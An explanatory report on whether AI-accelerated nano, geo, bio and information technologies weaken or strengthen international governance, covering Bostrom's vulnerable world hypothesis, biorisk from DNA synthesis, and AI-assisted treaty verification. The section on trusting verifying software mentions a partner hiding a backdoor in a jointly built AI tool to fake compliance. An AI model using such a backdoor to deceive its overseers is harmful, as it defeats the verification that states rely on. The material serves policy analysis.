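# Do AI-powered nano, geo, bio and information technologies weaken or strengthen global and regional governance?

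## What the question asks, and which technologies it covers

Artificial intelligence (AI) is speeding up work in four kinds of technology. Nanotechnology builds with structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Geotechnology is used to observe or alter the Earth. Biotechnology works with living things and their molecules, and information technology works with data. What people do with any of these can affect other countries, and states manage those effects through treaties, international organisations and shared rules. The question is whether AI, by making the technologies cheaper and more powerful, weakens or strengthens those arrangements.

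### Governance without a government

Ruggie's *Foreword* (2010) to a book on the United Nations gives the usual definition of global governance as governance in the absence of government. With no world parliament, states and others manage their common problems through treaties, customary law, standing organisations and settled habits, such as treating an embassy as outside local jurisdiction. Parties to the Outer Space Treaty, for example, promised not to station nuclear weapons in orbit, though no police force enforces that promise. *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025), a survey by the United Nations Secretary-General, mentions allegations that an unnamed state has tested a space object possibly connected with such weapons.

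Regional governance is the same activity among the states of one region. For example, the European Union's Cybersecurity Act set up a voluntary scheme for certifying the security of internet-connected devices. Regional bodies also endorse rules developed elsewhere. Kavanagh (2019), in *New Tech, New Threats, and New Governance Challenges*, reports that the European Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and the Organization of American States endorsed norms for state conduct online drafted by a United Nations expert group.

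A multilateral institution is an organisation or treaty body, such as the World Trade Organization, through which many states act under common rules. State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. For example, a government may outlaw ransomware, the software criminals use to lock a hospital's files and demand payment, but it lacks state capacity in this area if it can neither trace the attackers nor get the hospital running again.

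The terms are connected because multilateral institutions get nearly all their power from their member states. States made the rules of the traditional system and enforced them, in Ruggie's words, "when they felt like (and were capable of) enforcing them". A technology that reduces the capacity of many states therefore weakens the institutions too. But a technology that strengthens states does not necessarily strengthen the institutions, since one that makes a single state much stronger may only make it more willing to ignore the others.

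States are also no longer the only parties that matter. *Global governance* (Koenig Archibugi, 2019) describes governance as social steering that can work through self-organisation and negotiation among equals as well as through hierarchy and command. Governance in this sense can include companies, charities and technical bodies. When Ruggie wrote, some 77,000 firms operated across borders, and more than 2,500 investment treaties let such firms take a government to binding arbitration, in some cases over a change in its regulations.

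### What AI adds to each family

AI belongs to the information family, and it is also the tool that the other three now share.

In nanotechnology, AI shortens the search for the right conditions to make a material. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous epitaxial atomic-layer synthesis via real-time computer vision of electron diffraction*, describe a system that works out on its own how to grow a crystalline film 25 nanometres thick. A laser blasts material off a solid target and onto a heated base. A computer-vision model reads the electron-diffraction pattern two or three times a second to identify which crystal is forming, and an optimisation program then picks the temperature, oxygen pressure and laser rate for the next film. The system settled on a combination after 27 films, at about twenty minutes each. Testing every combination of ten settings for each control would have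 taken a thousand films. A skilled grower would probably not test them all either, so the thirtyfold saving probably overstates the system's advantage somewhat. Liang and colleagues expect the method to work for other materials and for chip manufacturing.

In biology, AI helps researchers analyse data, design proteins and look for drugs, while cloud laboratories let customers run experiments remotely. The United Nations survey lists a risk for each benefit. Protein-design tools might produce harmful agents that evade export controls, and language models might reduce the expertise needed to make a biological weapon. However, someone still has to turn a digital design into a molecule, often by ordering the DNA from a company that synthesises it.

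In information technology, AI finds patterns and anomalies in more data than any staff could read. It helps defenders respond faster to intrusions and helps attackers plan them. It also produces convincing forgeries of voices and faces.

Writers use "geo" in two senses, one of which is Earth observation. Satellites have supplied images for environmental policy since the first Landsat in 1972, but there is now too much imagery and too few people on the ground to establish what it shows. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (2025) presents an AI model meant to address this problem. The model learned from about 3 billion observations, including photographs, radar, laser measurements of height, climate records and Wikipedia text, and it summarises each ten-metre patch of land as 64 numbers a year. Someone who knows what grows in a limited number of fields can then look for similar numbers elsewhere. According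 to *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (2026), the yearly layers for 2017 to 2024 are public and cover nearly the whole globe except the poles. A ministry with no satellite of its own can use them. They suit the study of forests and farmland, but a yearly summary at ten metres can't show brief events such as the passage of a convoy.

The other sense is alteration. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most often with particles in the upper atmosphere. So far AI helps with the planning. An emulator, a neural network that imitates a slow climate model, can run many scenarios with little computation once trained on enough simulations. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025) introduced a training set of 33,739 simulated years from ten climate models, the first of its kind to include particle injection. *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using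 Differentiable Climate Models* (2026) uses differentiable models, which let a computer calculate how a small change in each input would alter the result and so search for the intervention that comes closest to a chosen target.

Technologies in these two senses may affect governance in opposite ways. Observation tends to give many states the same information about the world, which makes an agreement easier to check. Alteration could let one state, or a small group, change the climate of all the others without asking them. *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies* (2026), for example, involves both, because it examines how readily and how soon the effects of an injection could be detected. A government that cannot tell those effects from ordinary weather will struggle to hold anyone responsible for them.

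### Where the idea of convergence came from

The practice of grouping these technologies began in the United States in the early 2000s, when Mihail Roco of the National Science Foundation and the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge led a programme on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, which they called NBIC. Roco reasoned that once engineers can work at the scale of molecules, they can apply related methods to cells, chips and nerve endings, and progress in one field produces tools for another. In this report, "converging technologies" means once-separate fields that now supply each other with tools. The film-growing system is a small example, since software for recognising objects in pictures runs a materials laboratory.

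Roco and Bainbridge were mainly interested in improving human performance. The list of nano, geo, bio and information technologies replaces cognitive science with geotechnologies, which shifts attention from people's abilities to things that states share, such as the atmosphere.

In 2008 Roco proposed an international forum or consultative group for convergence, and he listed levels at which governments could act, from adapting existing rules to making new international agreements. He did not think convergence called for a world regulator, and much of what he recommended for managing risk was voluntary.

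Sixteen years later, the complexity scientist Dirk Helbing and the ethicist Marcello Ienca asked for considerably more, arguing that rules made field by field no longer fit. Most rules cover one domain, such as medical devices, or one technology, as the European Union's AI Act does, but a brain implant with sensors and learning software falls under several sets of rules at once. Export controls have the same problem because they rely on sector-by-sector lists of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses.

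Helbing and Ienca add that official risk categories miss effects that arise only when technologies are combined. Regulators test nanomaterials mostly for chemical toxicity. They lack adequate standards for how the particles clump together or interact with radiation over the long term, although wireless devices inside the body would depend on that interaction with radiation. Binding law also applies only within the state or union that passed it, while the technology's effects cross borders. Helbing and Ienca want lawyers to read existing treaties more broadly and would consider extending the ban on biological weapons to cover combinations of biological and digital components. They also raise the possibility of a new specialised organisation.

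The point about borders is the least specific to their case, because borders limit tax law as much as the law on implants. It supports international regulation in general. The point about combinations is specific to convergence, but it rests on a literature review and on examples, many of which they acknowledge are still in development. They do not compare field-by-field rules that failed with joint rules that worked. Widening a body's remit also does not necessarily give it more power. By their own account, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries, already has a working party that covers biotechnology, nanotechnology and converging technologies together, but no binding international rules have come of it.

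A treaty confined to one field can still take account of new developments. According to the United Nations survey, the biological and chemical weapons conventions each provide for a conference every five years at which members assess new science, though this doesn't guarantee that they will agree on anything.

### What "weaken" and "strengthen" can mean

An institution can gain or lose ground in four respects, and much of the disagreement comes from people who have different ones in mind:

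- what it can find out, for instance whether a laboratory is making a banned agent;
- what it can decide, which for most multilateral institutions means what enough of their members will agree to;
- what it can enforce, with its own powers or, far more often, with those of its members;
- whether governments and publics accept its authority as legitimate.

A single technology can raise one of these and lower another. According to the United Nations survey, nanotechnology is making chemical and biological agents easier to produce, transport and deliver. It is also making possible portable detectors that identify such agents on the spot, before a laboratory confirms the result, and that can be mounted on remote-controlled vehicles. A body responsible for preventing the use of these agents might then know more than before but prevent less, so neither "stronger" nor "weaker" would fully describe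 the change.

The four also matter to different degrees. International organisations have never had much power of enforcement, because their members limit it tightly. On Ruggie's account, they are good at setting agendas, spreading norms and lending collective legitimacy to what states do. Damage to trust may therefore harm them more than damage to their powers. Eleonore Pauwels, writing for the United Nations (2018), had this in mind when she warned that forged videos could weaken trust between citizens and the state, and among states. She was equally worried about surveillance. A government that uses it to control private behaviour can put human rights beyond the reach of the bodies that monitor those rights.

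Whether governance has weakened also depends on the baseline. An institution can keep all its powers and still fall behind if its task grows, and most official warnings should be read in this sense. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026* (2026), which draws on the views of 192 scientists and technologists, concludes that gaps in governance are the dominant source of risk because capabilities are outpacing the rules. This is an expert judgment that the gap is widening, and it would hold even if no institution had declined.

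Some of this gap predates present-day AI. Ruggie wrote in December 2008 of a widespread and growing sense that global governance was not working well. In 2019, Kavanagh found that states were notoriously slow to adopt new rules while companies raced ahead, and that strategic competition among the leading powers was already splitting regulation along national lines. She thought uncoordinated national rules would probably be ineffective. Any effect AI has is on institutions that were already struggling, so a poor record in 2026 is not in itself evidence of that effect.

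People have given four answers to the question. The first is that the technologies weaken states and the institutions states have built, because the technologies are, as Pauwels put it, increasingly decentralised and beyond state control. The second is that they make it easier for states to check on one another and act together, for example by spotting anomalies at nuclear sites. The third, which draws on the kind of scholarship that *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) surveys, is that they shift power to the few states and companies that control data and computing resources. The fourth is that the technologies themselves determine little, and who gains depends on political choices about rules and access.

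## The view that these technologies erode states and international institutions

The pessimistic view predates AI. It starts from the idea that a state's authority depends partly on its ability to protect the people inside its borders, and that international institutions depend on states. Its supporters argue that technology increasingly lets small groups cause large-scale harm, and that treaties come too slowly to prevent this. They add that bodies set up to monitor one field miss threats that combine several, and that governments that cannot protect their citizens lose their claim to obedience.

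### Von Neumann and the size of the Earth

The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, attributed the problem to geography. He argued that since the mid-eighteenth century, faster machines and communications had widened the area over which people carried out tasks more than they had shortened the tasks, because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities. Firms, markets and states adapted by growing larger. But by 1940 even the larger countries of continental western Europe were too small to survive a major military defeat. He expected nuclear weapons soon to make every nation as vulnerable as Manhattan would have been in a war fought with the weapons of 1900.

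Once a technology's effects reach the whole globe, states have no larger territory to grow into. Regional groupings face the same problem, since a missile or a changed climate can cross their borders too.

Von Neumann used climate as his example of what might follow the bomb. Dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa stayed in the stratosphere for about three years, and he estimated that fifteen years of it might have cooled the world by six degrees Fahrenheit. He expected deliberate intervention in the climate within a few decades, and thought it would tie each nation's affairs to everyone else's more thoroughly than the threat of nuclear war had done. He was wrong about the timing, and wrong to suggest that energy might be free within a few decades, but his point about scale does not depend on the dates. He also warned that most first guesses about the political effects of technology turn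 out to be wrong.

### Large-scale harm without a state

Von Neumann was thinking mainly of governments, because only governments could build the weapons he feared. In the World Economic Forum's *The dark side of the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, Espen Barth Eide and Anja Kaspersen observe that mass harm used to require an army or a large, sophisticated organisation, which typically meant a state. The world therefore developed safeguards aimed at states, including treaties and deterrence. Deterrence works on a government because it has cities to lose, but a small group may have nothing comparable or may be impossible to identify.

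Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that the means of harm would spread. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, he wrote, and biological and chemical programmes had usually needed large-scale activity. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so knowledge alone would be enough for what he called "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Their products might also copy themselves, so a released organism could multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

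Biology has come closer to this description than Joy's other two fields. The lawyer Grant Wilson reported in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law*, in about 2012, that customers could order custom DNA online for a few thousand dollars and that second-hand synthesis machines were for sale on eBay. Making a weapon still takes much more than having the DNA, so researchers now run trials to test whether AI helps novices in biology.

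Nanotechnology supports this view much less. The self-copying machines that Joy feared do not exist, and the AI-run system for growing crystalline films needs a laser and a well-equipped laboratory. Hughes (2007), in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, took Joy's fears seriously but cited calculations that runaway nanomachines would probably run out of resources, burn up or spread slowly enough for people to respond. The claim that states are losing control of force therefore rests mostly on biology and software. It is already partly true of software, because criminal groups can mount attacks with the reach of a multinational company, though so far these attacks do far less damage than the weapons Joy had in mind would.

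### Treaties that come too late

The philosopher Nick Bostrom explains in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) why international agreements take so long. Someone has to make the case for an agreement and answer objections. Governments then negotiate a version they can all accept, work out the details and set up bodies to run it. One reluctant country can hold this up for years, and by the time it is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

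International controls can lag far behind a new weapon, as they did with nuclear weapons. The United States tested its first bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, was founded in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970, after five states had tested weapons. Governments still had time to negotiate, because each new nuclear power first had to build an industry. A dangerous biological method could spread within days of being published. Bostrom adds that governments might need protection in place before the danger was clear enough to convince them, or before those who understood it could explain it without revealing the method.

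Von Neumann thought it hopeless to ban dangerous lines of research in advance because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together. Military secrecy came nearest to separating them, and it held for perhaps five years at a time. Anyone who cheated on a ban would also benefit from this closeness, so the ban would have to be enforced everywhere, and a world with an authority capable of that would already have solved its international problems.

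Joy wanted to try anyway. He cited the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, which the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned into a general rule. But he accepted that verifying a similar renunciation of commercial technologies would take inspection on an unprecedented scale. Hughes replied that the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after the convention, and that a complete ban on work with dangerous pathogens would also stop research on the vaccines and detectors that other countries need to defend themselves against a country that breaks the ban.

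Critics are right that treaties adapt slowly, but this affects some parts of a treaty more than others. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons whatever method produces them, so it already covers weapons designed with AI. Negotiators have had much more trouble adding a way to check compliance. They began talks on strengthening the convention in the 1990s, and the United States rejected the resulting draft in 2001. Rapid technical change may therefore do less damage to the rules than to an institution's ability to find out who is breaking them.

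### Combined threats and separate treaty bodies

A benchtop DNA synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA instead of ordering it from a company that might check the order. In *Existential threats beyond the bomb*, Seifert, Iftekhar and Duforest (2023) worry about someone combining such a machine with a language model that gives advice and robots that carry out some of the steps. Each removes a different obstacle, and no regulator has to consider all three together under the field-by-field rules that Helbing and Ienca criticise.

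Existing treaties leave many of the risks from these technologies uncovered. Wilson examined the Convention on Biological Diversity, its protocol on the safety of modified organisms, the Biological Weapons Convention and several agreements on human dignity. He concluded that none of them sufficiently regulates the catastrophic risks of bioengineering. For nanomaterials, Hughes found mainly trade rules on potentially toxic substances, which encourage governments to follow international safety standards but have no means of enforcing them. Rickli and Vllasi (2025), in *The Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk*, consider security frameworks built around states inadequate now that non-state actors are gaining access to AI and biotechnology.

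A body that watches only one technology can still stop an attack that combines several, because blocking any necessary step is enough. Someone who screens DNA orders does not need to understand language models, as long as attackers still have to order DNA. According to Seifert and colleagues, a few companies dominate DNA synthesis, and most of them screen orders voluntarily. Benchtop machines could let attackers make DNA themselves, out of the screeners' view. Convergence is therefore most dangerous where it makes the last difficult step easy, so regulators need to know which step that is.

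### Protection and legitimacy

Finally, the argument holds that people who obey a government because it protects them have less reason to do so when it cannot. The political scientist John Herz made a similar argument about nuclear weapons and the territorial state in the 1950s. Eleonore Pauwels, in her article for the United Nations, adds that moral responsibility for AI systems no longer belongs to states alone, because developers, users and hackers now share it. A government that is attacked may have no other government to complain to, and multilateral institutions have the same difficulty because they deal mainly with governments. In the extreme case, a state becomes what the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson call an "absent Leviathan", too weak to govern.

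This is the weakest part of the argument, because states have sometimes grown after failing to protect people. Hughes notes that the American government expanded its programmes for detecting and countering biological attacks after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. Bostrom thinks that if terrorists destroyed a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. A rich government can respond to fear by spending money and hiring police, but a poor one that repeatedly fails to protect people may well lose support. The American case offers no evidence about that.

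### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom gives the fullest version of the argument. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

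Nick Bostrom calls the arrangement that would have to change the "semi-anarchic default condition". It has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. States also have no reliable way to solve coordination problems with each other when their vital security interests are at stake. And human motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

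He distinguishes four types of vulnerability and names each after an imagined case. (Strangelets are hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into their own kind.)

| Imagined case | What goes wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" (type 1) | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Very effective preventive policing in every country |
| "Safe first strike" (type 2a) | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have strong incentives to do so | Global governance that can bind states |
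| "Worse global warming" (type 2b) | A great many actors each do slight damage, which adds up | Global governance that makes every state do its part |
| "Surprising strangelets" (type 0) | A technology carries a hidden danger that causes disaster by accident | More caution by the first user, provided that less careful ones do not follow |

Only "easy nukes" describes power shifting from states to small groups. In "safe first strike", the danger comes from states themselves, so a concern only with weak states would miss it, and giving states more capacity might make it worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. He suggests that future versions of this case might involve biological weapons, drone swarms, AI or atomically precise manufacturing.

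### The arithmetic of many actors

The "easy nukes" case depends heavily on numbers. Suppose each person or group able to cause a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The chance that a given actor does not is 0.999999. If the actors decide independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.999999 multiplied by itself once for each actor. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one catastrophe:

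1 − (1 − p)^N

Here *p* is each actor's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and *N* is the number of actors. With 1,000 actors, the risk of catastrophe is about 0.1% a year. It rises to 1% with 10,000 actors, 9.5% with 100,000 and 63% with a million, even though each actor's chance stays the same. Over ten years, the risk is about 1% with 1,000 actors, and catastrophe is almost certain with a million.

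Nobody has measured the one-in-a-million figure, and the formula wrongly assumes that actors are independent. Members of an organisation act together, and governments can watch the organisation. If the million people belonged to 1,000 organisations, each with a one-in-a-million chance of acting as a body, the yearly risk would fall back to 0.1%. Dependence can also raise the risk. Others can learn from one attack what is possible, and some may copy it, so each actor's chance goes up after the first disaster. With *p* held fixed, the yearly risk from a million actors could be anywhere from one in a million, if they all act together or not at all, to certainty, if one actor's attempt always rules out the others'.

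Access also does not guarantee ability. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and neither is known to have killed anyone with either. Bostrom allows for this with a case he calls "moderately easy nukes", in which five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small, bulky bomb. He thinks this might not threaten civilisation, because most cities would probably escape. But the difficulty of making a weapon is less reassuring when a single success could do more harm. If the same five people spent the year on a pathogen that could kill billions after one release, only one such group would have to succeed.

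The estimated risk depends heavily on the assumptions. If only one in a hundred of the million people with access has the necessary ability, the yearly risk drops from 63% to 1%. If defences also stop nine in ten attempts, it drops to 0.1%, the same as for the original 1,000 actors.

Writers disagree about whether defences will improve that much. Bostrom says a vulnerability closes once protection becomes reasonably affordable, and he wants governments to speed up protective technologies, such as outbreak monitoring and better air filters, relative to dangerous ones. Joy expected defences to come too late and to be as dangerous as what they defended against. His example was a proposed shield against nanomachines, itself made of nanomachines, that might malfunction and attack living things. This objection is weak against air filters but stronger in computing, where, according to the World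 Economic Forum article, attack is easier than defence and most states can do more damage than they can prevent.

Modest improvements might do little to reduce the risk from "easy nukes" technologies. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction would reduce it by only 5% or 10%. The formula gives a larger reduction, from 63% to 39%, but it treats the relevant numbers as known. Bostrom does not know whether devastating civilisation would take one such person or many thousands, so he spreads his uncertainty roughly evenly over several powers of ten. Halving the number of such people is a small change on that scale, about three-tenths of one power of ten. By this reasoning, a useful defence has to cut successful attacks by factors of ten or a hundred, and few defences would do so unless most countries adopted them.

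### A demand for stronger institutions

Bostrom concludes that the world needs more governance. It needs policing good enough to stop almost any individual from preparing mass murder, and a way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. To illustrate the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output. He doesn't endorse the scheme outright. He acknowledges that such powers could protect despots from rebellion, and he doesn't decide whether the benefits would outweigh the harms overall.

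Most of the other writers who make the pessimistic case also propose a larger role for international institutions. Hughes wants international agencies with power to verify and enforce, and Wilson wants a new treaty with a body of experts. Pauwels asks the United Nations to act as a bridge between countries that lead in technology and countries that receive it. Even Joy's renunciation would need inspectors. Von Neumann called for new political forms without specifying them, and in the meantime trusted in patience and a long series of small, correct decisions.

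A need for institutions does not by itself create them. For decades both superpowers acknowledged the threat of nuclear annihilation, yet they agreed only on limited disarmament. Fear of small groups, however, has already led the United Nations Security Council to extend its rules. Resolution 1540 (2004) required every state to adopt measures to keep weapons of mass destruction out of the hands of non-state actors, a requirement that reaches well into domestic law. Three years later Hughes judged that most countries had not brought their own rules into line with international agreements of this kind. The Council had lost none of its existing powers, but its ability to enforce rules had grown much less than its ability to make them, so it was falling behind a growing task.

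Bostrom's demand could also be met in a way that would not help multilateral institutions. He writes that, for his hypothesis, it would be enough in theory if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. The world would then have more capacity for global governance in his sense, but states might decide very little through the treaties and organisations they now use to make decisions together.

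## The view that they make verification and coordination easier

Most pessimists call for stronger institutions. Supporters of the second view think the same technologies can supply part of what those institutions lack. Governments sometimes turn down agreements they might want because they could not tell whether the other side was complying, or because the checks would expose their own secrets. Cheaper and less intrusive checks would make more agreements worth signing. AI might also make agreements easier to negotiate and apply some rules automatically.

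### Cheaper watching

Verification mostly means searching a lot of uneventful material for the rare thing that matters. In 2021, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had more than 1,300 cameras running around the clock at nuclear facilities as part of its safeguards, which also include accounting and inspections. The agency says only about 275 inspectors regularly work on site, though the IAEA (2025) counted more than 3,000 inspections in 2024.

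One of the clearest reductions in verification work so far has been at Euratom, the regional body whose inspectors check nuclear sites in the European Union. The inspectors used to go through surveillance footage by hand. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) describes a tool that they train themselves to pick out periods when relevant activity may have occurred, which an inspector then reviews. In one six-month period, the tool cut the number of events for close review from 700 to 11.

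The saved labour is useful only if the discarded events were harmless. The Centre states that the tool still catches everything that matters, but gives no error rates. Real diversions of nuclear material are also very rare, so there are few examples to train on. A cheat would also try to make a diversion look like routine work. The figures are therefore better evidence that the tool saves labour than that it catches cheats. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, the summary of a January 2025 workshop, reports gains in reviewing footage and sorting public information, but concludes that AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions.

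Satellites could extend this kind of watching to places that inspectors cannot enter. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and Russia opposes intrusive inspections. In *Inspections without Inspectors*, Morić and Korda (2025) propose an interim agreement that would rely on satellites instead. Each side would open its missile silos at agreed times as satellites passed over, and paint codes on its bombers and mobile launchers. AI would help find, classify and count the bombers in optical and radar images. Each side could also uncover the tops of its missiles so that the other could count the warheads. Satellites cannot distinguish warheads from decoys, but the count would still set an upper limit, because a missile with three visible objects carries at most three warheads.

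Whether such monitoring strengthens an institution depends on who receives the images. Data from a state's own satellites and sensors, which diplomats call national technical means, goes to that state first, and it can choose what to share. An international body gains only if it can buy or demand the data, run the software itself and use the results without the owner's permission. Commercial satellites have made the data easier to obtain. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda 2026) recounts how open-source researchers discovered 320 new Chinese missile silos in 2021.

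### Checking without exposing secrets

A state that agrees to dismantle warheads has to show that they are real. Otherwise it could dismantle fakes and secretly keep the real weapons. But measurements good enough to expose a fake would also reveal the design, which a rival could use to improve its defences. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), worry about such leaks had kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years.

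*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes one solution, an "information barrier" of electronics or software that hides the raw data from the inspector and shows only "pass" or "fail". But each side then has to worry that the other has rigged the electronics.

Researchers at Princeton developed a way to compare warheads without electronics in the measurement. *ZKPs* (2020) describes how the owner prepares two films, each exposed with the negative image of a warhead, and seals them in boxes. One box goes behind a reference warhead and the other behind the object awaiting dismantlement. Radiation passing through each object adds a positive image to the negative. If the objects are identical, both films turn uniformly grey, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. A cheating owner could prepare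 one film to match a fake, but if the inspector decides at random which box goes where, this fails half the time. Ten rounds with fresh films would reduce the chance of cheating undetected to about one in a thousand. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a neutron experiment that confirmed key parts of the method.

The same principle works for records. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies it to declarations of where warheads are. Suppose a treaty allows each side 100 warheads, and one side has 95, with 12, 30, 21, 17 and 15 at its five bases. It wants to prove that it is within the limit without telling its rival how many warheads each base holds.

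1. For each base, the state combines the count with a long random number and turns the pair into a hash, a short code that nobody can work backwards from. It hands over the five hashes and can no longer change its figures without detection. (Without the random number, the rival could hash every count from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.)
2. A program that both sides have examined receives the five counts, confirms that they match the hashes, adds them up and compares the total with 100. It displays only "within the limit" or "over it".
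3. The inspectors choose one base at random. The state reveals its figure for that base, and the inspectors go there and count. The other four figures stay secret.

The third step is necessary because the program can check only the figures it receives. If the base declared at 30 really holds 40, the true total is 105, but the display still reads "within the limit". A visit to one base chosen at random has a one-in-five chance of exposing this. With new declarations and a new random visit every year, the chance of catching a state that cheats every year is 67% over five years and 89% over ten. These visits would miss a sixth base that the state never declared, so the method also needs satellites or other intelligence. The parties must also fix the question in advance, because a rival who could keep changing the limit and asking again would find the exact total in about seven questions.

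In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers inspection by software a great improvement on inspection by people, who remember what they see, because programmers can write code that keeps only the result. Harack is mainly discussing agreements about AI. A non-profit organisation, a British government institute and the AI company Anthropic have already shown that they can examine one another's code and then run it on private data.

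This kind of verification relies mainly on cryptography and little on AI. Its benefit to institutions also depends on who is allowed to run the check. If two great powers check only each other, other countries have to take their word for the result. An inspectorate that received the result directly could report it to all members, but it would still depend on them to act. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats verification and enforcement as separate for this reason, and notes that the IAEA mainly refers apparent violations to states, through the United Nations Security Council.

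### Trust in the verifying software

Critics object that this only replaces trust in a rival with trust in a program. A state may fear that the program will leak its secrets, clear a cheating rival, or falsely accuse the state itself. Even unfounded suspicion can do damage. In November 2025 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, had to reject suggestions that AI had influenced the agency's conclusions about Iran, whose nuclear sites had been attacked that June. Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran still capable of building nuclear weapons* quotes his reply that "our findings are made by human inspectors".

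The simplest remedy is open code, because, as Harack points out, all parties can inspect a program down to the last byte. This is easy for the program that adds up five numbers, but the parties must then make sure that the program they inspected is the one running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one tool for this, secure boot, which lets a computer start only software that carries a trusted authority's cryptographic signature. But the parties must still trust whoever holds the signing key and whoever made the chip. Harack would not rely on today's commercial versions of such protected hardware if the United States or China tried hard to break them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) estimates that a scalable system for highly sensitive secrets might take a few years of intense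 effort.

Open code helps much less with an AI model that picks out suspicious footage, because the model's behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers, and reading them does not show what it will overlook. The parties would have to test the model, preferably with examples that each side had prepared in secret.

Rivals could also build the tool together, so that neither has to accept the other's product. One precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites the treaty, but warns that one partner could hide a backdoor in the tool and later use it to fake compliance.

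Another safeguard is to have several separately built systems examine the same evidence, so that a backdoor in one would show up as a disagreement with the others. If two image-reading programs each miss 5% of violations, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25% of violations will get past both. But programs trained on the same pictures may well miss the same 5%. Each extra program also needs access to the secret data, so the parties would have to run them all in a place both sides guard, such as the neutral data centre Harack proposes. These remedies work best for the simplest checks, to which AI contributes least.

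### Cheaper negotiation

A large treaty conference runs several working groups at once and produces successive drafts in several languages. A rich country can send lawyers and scientists to every group, but a small island state may have two people for the whole conference. An AI system could translate each draft as it appeared, mark the changes, compare the new wording with treaties the country had already signed and suggest a reply. It could also estimate what each proposal would cost each party. Small delegations should gain more from this than large ones, which already have staff to do this work.

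Negotiators used computer modelling long before present-day AI. During the talks on the law of the sea in the late 1970s, a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed delegates how different fees and taxes would affect a company mining the deep seabed, which helped them settle the financial terms. The United States nevertheless voted against the finished convention in 1982, chiefly because it objected to the rules on seabed mining. The model had helped with the calculations, but it could not overcome a government's unwillingness to agree. AI could shorten some of the delays that Bostrom lists, such as drafting and working out details, but one country could still hold everything up.

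AI's use in nuclear safeguards might also be an easier subject for negotiators to agree on. Alvira (2026), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, finds that discussions of AI at Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings have been vague, and expects resistance if they turn to AI in the command of nuclear weapons. She suggests starting with AI's technical benefits for IAEA safeguards, which might lead to limited cooperation on other matters. Grossi's denial over Iran suggests that even AI's use in safeguards is hard to keep out of politics.

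To benefit, small states would need AI assistants that work well in their languages and do not expose their bargaining positions. A delegation risks revealing its final offer if it types it into a system run by a company from the country it is negotiating with. Small states would also need to be included in negotiations, which better drafting software would not achieve. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, cites a United Nations estimate that only seven states, all rich, took part in all seven of the most important international initiatives on AI governance in 2024, while about a hundred took part in none.

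### Rules that machines apply

As governments hand more work to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own from plain-language instructions, they could have the agents apply treaties directly. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that follow their government's instructions except where this would break a particular treaty. The states would first agree on the treaty's text. Each would then build its agents to check every planned action against that text and refuse any that conflicted with it. For instance, an agent that arranges exports would decline to ship a DNA synthesiser to a buyer the treaty excluded.

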